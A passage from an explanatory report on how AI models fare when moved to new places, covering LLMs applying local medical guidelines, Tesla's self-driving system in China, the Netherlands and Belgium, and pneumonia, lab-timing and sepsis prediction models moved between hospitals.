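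Web search narrowed the gap almost as much as the correct guideline did, but both scores were much lower than with the guideline. When the models were given the wrong region's guideline, accuracy fell sharply for both kinds of case, even though the prompt still named the right region. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave vision-language models mismatched traffic rules.

Models also default to old rules within one country. On 630 US cases where the guidance had recently changed, models scored 70.9% on average, and supplying the updated guideline raised that by 15 points. Supplying the region's guideline raised scores by 13.2 points on the US cases and 18.9 points on the International cases. Much of the benefit of supplying a guideline is therefore unrelated to moving to another country.

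All seven models belong to one family, and Gemini models also generated the cases and graded the answers. The grader agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 sampled answers, but those came from US cases. If the grader leans towards American practice, it may have misjudged some of the International answers.

### Three causes of a wrong local answer

A model that gives the wrong local answer may never have learned the local rule, may have learned it but followed the default instead, or may have recalled it but misapplied it. These problems need different remedies. Supplying the text of a law will help a model that hasn't learned it, but may do little for one that can't apply it to a complicated case.

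The simplest way to test whether a model has learned a rule is to ask for the rule by itself. For example, a developer could ask for the British threshold for treating a certain condition, then present a British patient just above that threshold. If the model can't state the threshold, it has probably never learned it. If it states the British threshold but applies the American one to the patient, it has fallen back on its default. If it applies the British threshold but misreads the patient's test result, it has misapplied the right rule.

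A wrong answer often indicates which mistake a model made. For 27 + 62 in base 9, the answer 89 suggests that the model added in base 10, while 80 suggests that it used base 9 but forgot to carry the 1 into the second column. *CrossLex* (2026), a legal benchmark covering 55 issues in China, California and Germany, uses wrong answers in a similar way. Some of its wrong options come from confusing jurisdictions, such as applying the Californian rule to a German case, which is a different mistake from overgeneralising a German rule.

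Thimmaiah and colleagues' prompts supplied every rule, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the errors. Comparing the swapped and new-symbol versions helps separate the two remaining causes. On short programs, new symbols lowered o3-mini's score by 16 points, while swapped operators lowered it by 59. The new symbols also made the programs take up more tokens, so that version wasn't easier in every respect. Most of the loss with swapped operators therefore seems to come from the operators' usual meanings.

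Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write out every step of a short program, including the rules it applied. With the detailed definitions, it got the whole sequence right for 32% of programs under the usual rules and 35% with swapped operators. Its mistakes can't have come mainly from applying the operators' usual meanings, because it did no better when those meanings were correct.

Liu and colleagues report on a model that could apply a rule but did so unreliably. The smallest model they tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Lucky guesses can't plausibly explain that, so the model must have been able to add in base 7. To tell whether its failed attempts used base 10 or contained other mistakes, we would need to see the wrong answers as well as these success rates.

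The medical results are harder to interpret because supplying a guideline can either give a model a rule it had not learned or lead it to apply one it had learned but would not have used. Either could explain why the models improved more on the International cases than on the US ones. With the right guideline in the prompt, the models still failed 23% of the International cases and 17.6% of the US ones. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to the difficulty of finding the rule for a particular patient in a long document. That would count as misapplying the guidance, and it affects the US cases almost as much as the International ones.

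## Driving systems taken to new countries

Companies usually adapt a driving system before launching it in a new country, so their records show how well the adapted system performs but rarely how much work the adaptation took.

Tesla has the fullest public record of taking a driving system to new countries. Its Full Self-Driving system, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates using camera images, and Tesla trains it on video from its own cars. A human driver must supervise it and stays legally responsible. Tesla has taken FSD from the United States to China and parts of the European Union. The signs, the roads and the habits of other drivers differ between these places, as do smaller rules such as who may use a bus lane. Traffic keeps right in all of them, so the moves don't test a change of driving side.

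### Bus lanes in China

In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that bus lanes were one of the biggest obstacles to FSD in China (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*). He explained that cars may use these lanes only at certain hours, and that a driver who enters at the wrong time gets an automatic ticket.

A car might need to act differently in the same bus lane at 8:30 and at 11:00, so the camera image of the lane is not enough. The car could avoid violations by never entering a bus lane, but it would lose time on every trip. Musk wanted the car to know the time and read the sign.

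A car would normally learn a country's driving conventions from local recordings, but Tesla had trouble using recordings from China. According to Musk, China did not let the company send training video abroad, and the US government did not let it train the system in China. Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025) reports that Tesla could not train on data from its 2 million cars in the country. The company instead used simulation and internet videos of Chinese streets.

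In Notebookcheck's *Tesla brings half-baked FSD to full-price customers in China*, Musk mentions public video as a source of street signs and traffic rules, and a simulator for practising bus lanes. This division makes sense because dashcam video shows what Chinese signs look like but normally lacks a record of the driver's steering and braking, which makes it less useful for copying how people drive. If Tesla used an American model to fill in the missing paths, as Zhu and colleagues did with AnyD, those paths could follow American rules.

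A simulator can show the same bus lane at two times of day and reward a different action each time, which is close to a controlled experiment on a single rule. However, a model can learn from it only the rules that the developers know about and have programmed, so simulation would be a poor way to learn how Chinese drivers actually merge or give way.

Notebookcheck reports that Tesla's China-specific software also used raw data recorded by pilot cars that had been driving in China since 2024. Neither article says how much of each kind of data went into training, so the Chinese launch cannot show how well training on video and simulation works without local recordings.

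### Fines after the February 2025 release

Tesla released a limited version of the system in China on 25 February 2025. It could change lanes, take ramps, respond to traffic lights and turn at city junctions, but Notebookcheck considered it far less capable than version 13, which American customers had. Drivers soon reported mistakes. According to Automotive World, the car blogger Chen Zhen posted footage of a test drive that led to seven fines. His car had driven in bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and gone straight on from turn-only lanes.

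Only some of these mistakes look like American habits. Going straight from a turning lane is against the rules in the United States too, so the car may have missed the arrows or chosen its lane too late. Entering bicycle lanes looks more like an American habit. California requires drivers to move into a bicycle lane before turning right, and a system that learned this from American drivers might do the same where the law forbids it.

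The solid lines are also a plausible case of a changed rule. In the United States, a single solid white line between lanes generally discourages crossing, and a double line prohibits it. A driver who learned there could treat a single line as advice. The same kind of mistake turned up in Europe a year later. The European Transport Safety Council's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* mentions videos of FSD crossing solid lines on Dutch roads, including one from April 2026 in which the owner notes that the move was not allowed. But a car may also cross a solid line because it failed to detect it. Comparing how often the system crosses single and double lines in the United States could help distinguish the two explanations. If it avoids crossing only the double ones there, it has probably learned the American rule.

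Clips like these can prove that the system can make a certain mistake, and several clips of the same mistake on different streets make a one-off glitch less likely. They can't show how often the mistake happens, because nobody knows how many uneventful drives went unposted, and a blogger is far more likely to publish the worst drive than an ordinary one. Seven fines in one drive would be terrible if that were typical, but much less so if it were the worst of 10,000 drives.

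Fines are also a flawed measure, because their number depends on the cameras as well as the driving. Where enforcement is automatic, every wrong turn into a bus lane may produce a ticket. The same car could make the same mistakes in an American city and never get one. An increase in fines after a move is therefore not evidence of a transfer gap unless researchers count violations the same way in both places.

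The Chinese state-owned news outlet Shine did count violations, and it included two local systems for comparison. Automotive World gives the results of a single session:

| Car | Traffic violations | Driver interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 34 | 24 |
| Li Auto L7 | 14 | 9 |
| Aito M9 | 14 | 12 |

The two local cars provide a rough baseline for Tesla, much as a Singapore-trained planner does for a Boston-trained one. The Chinese companies' cars each committed 14 violations, so a good share of Tesla's 34 might have occurred even without a move to a new country. On this evidence, at most 20 can be attributed to Tesla's system being foreign, and those 20 also include any violations caused by other weaknesses of its limited release. The three cars also differed in their sensors and software.

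A car that misreads one type of lane will repeat the mistake each time it meets one, so the violations are not independent. If they were, the gap between 34 and 14 would be hard to explain by chance, but the effective number of observations is smaller than the counts. Shine's count is better evidence than a clip because it includes other cars, though Shine is not neutral, since it is a state-owned outlet testing a foreign brand against domestic rivals.

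Tesla announced a free trial of the service from 17 March to 16 April 2025, then paused it, and on 24 March promised to release the feature once it had regulatory approval. According to Reuters, China's industry ministry had begun to require approval for such software updates in late February. Automotive World cites a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators were holding back full approval as leverage in trade talks with the United States. The pause is therefore weak evidence about how well the system drives. *Tesla drijft Nederland tot het uiterste* (Smid, 2025) reports that Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla had partial approval in China and hoped for full approval around February or March 2026.

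### A separate version for Europe

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for use in the Netherlands. According to CBS News' *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands*, this is a first for Europe and brings the country into line with what the United States allows.

However, RDW says that cars in Europe run different software versions with different functions, and that the American version of FSD is "NOT comparable" to the European one. Electrek (2026) also quotes RDW as saying that the European software "differs substantially" from the American. RDW does not list the differences, which could include new training on European recordings, stricter checks on the driver, or features that Tesla switched off.

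This limits what we can learn about transfer from the European launch. If the cars drive well in Amsterdam, that may be because American driving skills carry over, or because Tesla spent years collecting European data. Tesla had time to collect such data. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), says it had granted several test permits and that Tesla's own drivers had been able to try the system in Finland for several years.

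Because the versions differ, American evidence about FSD's safety doesn't automatically apply to European cars, whether it comes from Tesla's crash statistics or from the investigations critics cite. SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) describes two of these investigations. The US road safety agency opened one in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations, and a later one concerns nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. ETSC considers the investigations relevant to Europe, while acknowledging that RDW regards the versions as different. FSD also breaks traffic rules in the country where it was developed, so different local conventions can't explain all its violations abroad. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) mentions ignored red lights among the American complaints, and if FSD ran a red light in Rotterdam, the differences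 between Dutch and American law wouldn't be the reason.

### What the Dutch regulator tested

RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD. The tests included busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather.

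The authority also compared data from European test cars using FSD with data from the newest Tesla models without it. This is a better comparison than the one in Tesla's publicity. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that Tesla sent RDW a link to its American safety report in November 2024 and has claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Researchers objected that Tesla had compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks newer safety equipment. They also said that Tesla had counted its own cars' crashes only if an airbag went off, while the American figures included milder crashes.

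Comparing new Teslas with new Teslas removes differences in age and equipment, but not in drivers. If Tesla's employees drove the test cars, they were probably paying closer attention than ordinary owners, which would make FSD look safer than it will be when customers use it. RDW has not published the results, so outsiders can't check how large the advantage was or whether the two groups of cars used similar roads.

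Public statements appeared to conflict over how far the authority, RDW, had relied on Tesla's data. Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* quotes the minister, Vincent Karremans, as saying that the approval was not based on Tesla's statistics. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW said it had relied partly on data from the company. Both statements can be true if the minister meant the American publicity figures and RDW meant the European driving data, whose collection RDW says it checked.

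RDW reported that by mid-June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", or about 600 kilometres per car. (Stockopedia reports that the minister said miles, but Tesla had given 23.6 million kilometres a week earlier.) Unlike a collection of clips, this figure covers a known distance. But RDW does not define a relevant incident, and a car can cross a solid line or drive through a 30 km/h zone at 45 km/h without causing anything that would go into such a report. The figure is therefore some evidence against frequent serious crashes, but almost none about whether the cars follow Dutch rules.

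The record also reflects the combined performance of the car and its driver. Traficom says the system manages risk mainly through the driver's active monitoring and intervention. If the driver brakes in time to prevent an incident, the kilometre still counts as uneventful.

In April, ETSC asked RDW whether it had tested FSD in other member states, and how it knew that the system would be equally safe on their roads. RDW's June explanation refers to data from Europe without breaking it down by country. Tesla prepared the system for Dutch approval, and a good result in the Netherlands would not show that it is equally safe in Belgium or Finland, which have their own signs, customs and street rules.

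### Thirty-kilometre zones in Brussels

The most informative outside test came from Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. In July 2026, the group drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 kilometres over three days, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). It divided its routes into segments and counted how often the car broke the speed limit, so the results can be expressed as a rate.

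The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 segments in 30 km/h zones, or 55%. On those segments it averaged 44 km/h. In 20 km/h residential zones, it exceeded the limit in 42% of cases. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) also notes that the car often recognised the 30 km/h sign correctly and then displayed a limit of 50. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* adds that the switch came a few seconds later, without a new sign, and that the display was wrong in about 90% of the 30 km/h segments.

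There are at least three ways a car can end up speeding:

- The driver may have chosen a setting that allows it.
- The car may be following the wrong limit.
- The model may have learned from human drivers to go faster than the limit, or to keep up with traffic.

The test details help separate these possible causes. The group used the standard driving mode and switched off the speed offset, the setting that lets a driver exceed the limit, so the offset can't be the cause. The car also can't simply have been keeping up with others, because on stretches with no car ahead and no red light, it broke the limit slightly more often, in 59% of cases, and averaged about 46 km/h.

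The most natural remaining explanation is that the car had the wrong limit, and Autoblog.nl reports that it adjusted its speed to the 50 on its display. An ordinary sign-recognition system in a Citroën C3 gave the correct limit on every one of the same routes, so unclear signs weren't to blame. The Tesla may have given map data priority over the sign, or treated a zone sign as if it applied only to the next stretch of road. Neither error would come from American conventions, because 50 km/h is the usual limit in European towns and American limits are in miles per hour.

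Even so, the displayed limit can't fully explain the car's speed. The display was wrong in about 90% of the segments, but the car sped in only 55%, so in roughly a third of the segments it kept to 30 km/h or less even though the display was wrong. It may have been responding to narrow streets, parked cars or cyclists, as a human driver would. Comparing its speed where the display was right and where it was wrong would help, but the display was right in only about three of the 29 segments.

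The fix depends on the cause. If the limit comes from a faulty map, Tesla could correct the map without retraining the model. But if the model has learned to drive at 45 km/h on streets of a certain width, correcting the map might not slow the car down.

Cycle streets are a clearer case of a missing local rule. Belgian law bans drivers from overtaking cyclists on these streets and limits their speed to 30 km/h. The Tesla did not recognise the limit on any cycle street tested, and it repeatedly tried to pass cyclists until the human driver intervened. Overtaking a slow cyclist when there is room is normal on ordinary streets, so the car may have failed either to recognise the type of street or to apply its rule. The car was generally cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often let them go first, which suggests it had not lost its basic driving skills in Belgium.

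Johanna.be is an advocacy group, and it chose streets where speeding matters most to the people it represents, so its 55% is not an estimate for all Belgian roads. With only 29 segments, the true rate for similar streets could easily be 10 or 15 points higher or lower. Still, the group published its counts and videos and included a second car as a check, while RDW's test results came with none of these. The group also reported what the system did well, and readers who disagree with its view of the approval can still use its figures.

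The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, replied that the system learns and adapts over time, and that the driver stays fully responsible. The claim about learning is only reassuring if someone trains the system on Belgian cycle streets, because more driving elsewhere would not teach it the rule.

### From a 50% margin to 10%

European governments spent much of 2026 arguing about the speed offset. According to Traficom, this setting let a driver allow the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. The car did not always drive that fast, because it still adapted to the situation.

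Tesla gave regulators two reasons for the setting. The system sometimes detects a limit that is too low, and the driver needs a way to correct for that. A car that keeps strictly to the limit could also disrupt traffic where most people exceed it. In the second case, custom conflicts with law, as in the "Pittsburgh left". Traficom accepts that speeding is very common in Finland, but concludes from this that people would probably use the setting a great deal.

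FSD also has a contextual speed setting, which adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. The car can therefore follow local custom without any training on local data. In a town where everyone drives at 60 in a 50 zone, it may do so too. A regulator who only watched the car drive could easily think the model had learned this behaviour.

On 3 November 2026, RDW announced that it had approved lowering the ceiling on the speed offset from 50% to 10%. Tesla had requested the change, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The new ceiling matches an agreement that Germany's transport minister had announced on 6 October. RDW called the changes minor and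 said the system still works the same way.

In a 30 km/h zone, drivers could previously set the car to go up to 45 km/h. The November change lowered that ceiling to 33, but only if the car has identified the limit correctly. If it uses a limit of 50, as it often did in Brussels, a 10% margin allows 55. The speeding that Johanna.be measured happened with the offset switched off, so lowering the offset would not have prevented it.

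A second update, on 16 November, warned inattentive drivers earlier and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* adds that drivers must now scroll a control on the steering wheel to confirm a maximum speed above the displayed limit. Tesla had meanwhile loosened its reminders to American drivers. The two versions' rules for drivers were therefore diverging, regardless of any changes to the underlying model.

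Some of the other objections had nothing to do with rules. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa* reports that a Finnish official questioned hands-free driving at 80 km/h on icy roads, and that regulators asked how the system would handle moose. Winter recordings from any country with ice and moose could help address both concerns. The same article quotes a Danish official who was impressed by how well FSD handled rush hour in Copenhagen. The official had no obvious reason to flatter Tesla, but the impression came from a demonstration.

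### The European vote

RDW's approval is provisional and applied at first only in the Netherlands. Other member states may recognise it on their own territory, and by late November eleven had done so: Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Approval for the whole European Union requires a vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 states must be in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the population.

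The committee discussed the request in June and October 2026 without voting. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that a draft agenda for 15 December listed it "with possible vote". Germany has said it will support approval, while France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands. If the committee rejects the request, the Dutch approval must end within six months, and the national approvals based on it would also end.

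ETSC published its *Q&A* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks before that meeting. According to SicurAUTO.it, ETSC argues that RDW used an exemption procedure unsuited to such a large decision, with test criteria and results that the public can't see. It also argues that the speed offset breaks the international regulation on driver assistance. That regulation forbids a setting that makes the system exceed the limit it has detected, even by 10%. ETSC says that resetting the offset to zero at each start doesn't solve this, because the driver can set it again for the entire trip.

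ETSC also says it knows of no request under this procedure that the committee has rejected, and that a vote usually reaches the agenda only when the European Commission expects a majority. An approval would therefore be unsurprising. It would mean that enough governments accept the system with its safeguards, which include an attentive driver, but it would not be evidence that FSD has learned the traffic rules of 27 countries.

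### Wayve, Waymo and Uber

Wayve, a British company, trains a single network to drive from sensor data. It faces a larger change of rules in the United States, where traffic drives on the right instead of the left. The company has reportedly claimed that its American driving improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data and fortyfold after another 400 hours.

How much these multiples mean depends on how often the system needed help when it first arrived and how often it needs help at home. Suppose a safety driver in America first had to take over once per kilometre. A fivefold improvement would make that once every 5 kilometres, and a fortyfold one once every 40. If the system needed help every 50 kilometres in Britain, the fortyfold improvement would have almost closed the transfer gap. If it needed help only every 1,000 kilometres there, the same improvement would still leave it 25 times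 worse in America.

If the system could already drive and mainly had to learn which side to use, we would expect a steep early gain. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, 20 observed actions were enough to learn the side. But the first 100 hours also contained American signs, junctions and lane widths, and a model that starts out badly can improve quickly for many reasons. To isolate the effect of the driving side, Wayve could train one copy of its model on 100 hours of mirrored British driving and another on 100 hours of American driving, then test both in the same American city. Ideally, someone outside the company would choose the test routes and count the interventions.

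Wayve has good reason to present its progress favourably. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wayve raised $1.5 billion in February 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Microsoft and Uber, and planned commercial robotaxi trials in London that year. Wayve's figures may still be accurate, but an endorsement from Uber is not independent confirmation, because Uber is both an investor and a partner.

Wayve developed its system on British roads, so the service it launched with Uber in London in September 2026 does not test whether the system transfers to a new country. Waymo's robotaxis, developed in American cities, have to switch to driving on the left in both London and Tokyo. Hetzner notes that Waymo relies on detailed maps that need constant updating. Such a map can record which way each lane runs, as NOMAD's did, so a Waymo car may not have to work out the local side of the road. A successful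 launch in London would therefore be weak evidence that a network trained in Phoenix or San Francisco can adapt to left-hand traffic on its own.

Maps are less useful for rules that depend on what people do. British drivers must give way to a pedestrian who has stepped onto a zebra crossing, and many also slow down for someone waiting at the kerb. A map can mark the crossing, but the car still has to predict whether the person will cross. A useful report on a self-driving service would give the number of times a car approached a crossing where someone was waiting, and how often it stopped when it should have.

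Many of these services begin with a human on board, but the law may require one regardless of how well the system drives. Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel while Tesla's FSD is active, but the Italian transport ministry says that drivers in Italy must keep theirs on, even though Italy recognised the same Dutch approval. This difference reflects the two countries' laws and is not evidence that the car steers worse in Italy. Judging performance would require knowing how often the person intervened and what would have happened otherwise.

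## Prediction models moved between hospitals and between US states

Hospitals record what happened to each patient, so researchers can check a medical model moved to a new site against thousands of known outcomes. Hospitals also have conventions, such as taking routine blood samples before the morning round, which staff may do because the laboratory, nurses and doctors all keep to that timetable. Other habits are only partly conventional, such as who gets a scan from a portable machine or how sure a doctor must be before writing down a diagnosis. All of these habits affect the data that models train on.

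### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

The table gives each network's AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

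| Trained at | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Zech and colleagues compared networks' scores on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data with their scores on images from elsewhere, and found a statistically significant drop in three of five comparisons. The other two comparisons both used images from Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop could easily have been missed.

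As with the driving models, the size of the loss depends on the baseline. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell by 0.085 when it moved to NIH, but NIH's own network scored 0.750 on those images, only 0.033 better. The NIH network's AUC fell by 0.055 when it moved to Mount Sinai, where it was 0.107 worse than the local network. A local model is also an imperfect baseline, since NIH had few pneumonia cases to learn from. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) avoids this problem by using simulated data, for which the ideal predictor in the target setting is known. Even that predictor's accuracy changed as the simulated shift grew, because the task itself became easier or harder.

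The network trained at both hospitals had the largest drop in score, from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana, but mostly because its home score was inflated. The labels marked 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images as pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's. The published figures imply that about three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test match a patient with pneumonia at Mount Sinai with a patient without it at NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a program that ranked patients only by hospital, which scored 0.861. Within each hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.733 and 0.805, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance at either hospital alone.

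### Recognising the hospital

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

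The same thing can happen inside one hospital. A network perfectly distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model built for Mount Sinai alone could still learn to predict pneumonia from which scanner was used.

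Recognising a hospital doesn't prove that a network uses it to predict pneumonia. To test that, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, but the split between the hospitals differed:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
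| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did at the hospitals where they were trained, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. This is the best evidence in the study because the researchers deliberately varied the link between hospital and disease. The exact size of the decline in Indiana is uncertain because there were so few cases there.

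This failure resembles that of the classifier that relied on pasture to recognise cows, and it could happen even if every hospital defined pneumonia the same way. But the hospitals' labels also differed. Mount Sinai's labelling program counted an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the NIH and Indiana labels were stricter. The same image could therefore have different correct labels at different hospitals, which is concept shift.

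### When doctors order blood tests

Many medical models use electronic health records instead of images, and much of a record documents what staff decided to do. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) tested how well those decisions predict three-year survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals.

For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, merely having the test was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Most of these 233 tests were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol tests, which doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

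They then compared models that used a test's result with models that used its timing (the hour, the weekday and the time since the patient's previous test of that kind). Result or timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of those (68%).

White blood cell counts show why. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, lower than that of patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm (93.0% if the count was low, 91.4% if it was high). Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Night tests are also more common among inpatients, but adjusting for care setting removed only part of the pattern.

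Agniel and colleagues treat the timing of tests as useful information. For 127 of the 210 tests with enough repeat measurements, the best model used both the timing and the result. Timing reflects how worried the doctor is, which is information about the patient, so a model that discards it will be less accurate at the hospital where it was trained.

A model that relies on the time of a blood test could mislead at a hospital with a different timetable. The Boston study didn't move a model between hospitals, so the example here is made up. Suppose 10% of patients at each of two hospitals are at high risk. Hospital A orders a 4 am test for half of its high-risk patients and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 high-risk and 45 low-risk patients get one, so a patient tested at 4 am has a 53% chance of being at high risk. Hospital B takes blood from 90% of all patients at 4 am so that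 the results are ready for the morning round. There, 90 high-risk and 810 low-risk patients get the test, so a patient tested at 4 am has a 10% chance of being at high risk.

A model trained at hospital A that flags everyone with a 4 am test would flag 900 of the 1,000 patients at hospital B, and 810 of them would be false alarms. Patients at the two hospitals are equally ill and only the testing schedule differs, but that changes the right prediction for the same input if the model relies on the hour of the test.

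Diagnosis codes cause similar problems. Agniel and colleagues point out that the date on a diabetes code shows when the disease was diagnosed, not when it began, and that payment rules can influence which code a doctor uses for a visit. They cite earlier research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. A model trained before such an incentive would predict too few depression codes afterwards, even if depression had not become more common.

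This issue still affects newer models. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model based on series of blood tests from a university hospital. The paper notes that sicker patients have more tests, and that even the pattern of missing tests may carry clinical information.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Version 1 used the same coefficients everywhere, so each hospital in effect applied it zero-shot, without retraining it on local patients.

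Andrew Wong and colleagues published the best-known outside test of the model in 2021, using patients in Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its positive predictions were correct. Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, and the lowest is slightly worse than guessing. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested it in two county emergency departments.

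The number of false alarms depends heavily on how researchers count them. If 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, staff must check about eight patients to find one case. Yet *Transforming sepsis management* gives about 109 alerts per true case for the same Michigan test. The larger figure probably includes repeated alerts and only those cases in which sepsis began soon after an alert. A later Michigan test of version 2 showed a similar spread, with 69 alerts for each case within four hours but only 8 for each case at any point in the hospital stay.

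Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for version 1's poor results. One is that it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score would partly repeat the doctor's suspicion. How early doctors order antibiotics can vary between hospitals. The researchers also mention that the labels used to judge version 1 did not reflect clinical criteria.

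Epic released version 2 of the model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems from August 2023 to March 2025. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

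| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and reached AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 was better at every site. It also predicted sepsis reasonably well before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Version 1 did not, which fits the suspicion that it relied on doctors' actions.

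The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from local training, because version 2 also uses a different kind of model. The results also don't show how version 2 would perform without local training, because all four sites trained it locally before launch.

Even after local training, catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 37 at Emory but 14 in Michigan. The AUC doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on how a hospital's patients rank against one another. Hospital workflow also mattered, because a hospital that draws blood faster gets a usable score for more of its patients. Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 9.8% at Emory.

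The definition of sepsis also depends on what staff do. A visit counted as sepsis only if the patient had signs of organ failure and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A hospital where doctors order cultures more readily may therefore record more sepsis among equally sick patients. The alerts could also prompt such orders and make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is some evidence against this.

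### Splitting a loss into two parts

None of these hospital studies measures how much of the drop in performance comes from changed inputs and how much from changed answers. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a way to do this when a developer has labelled data from both places.

Suppose a model moves from a home hospital to a new one, and the only input that matters is whether someone is an inpatient or an outpatient:

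| | Outpatients | Inpatients | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, home | 80% | 20% | |
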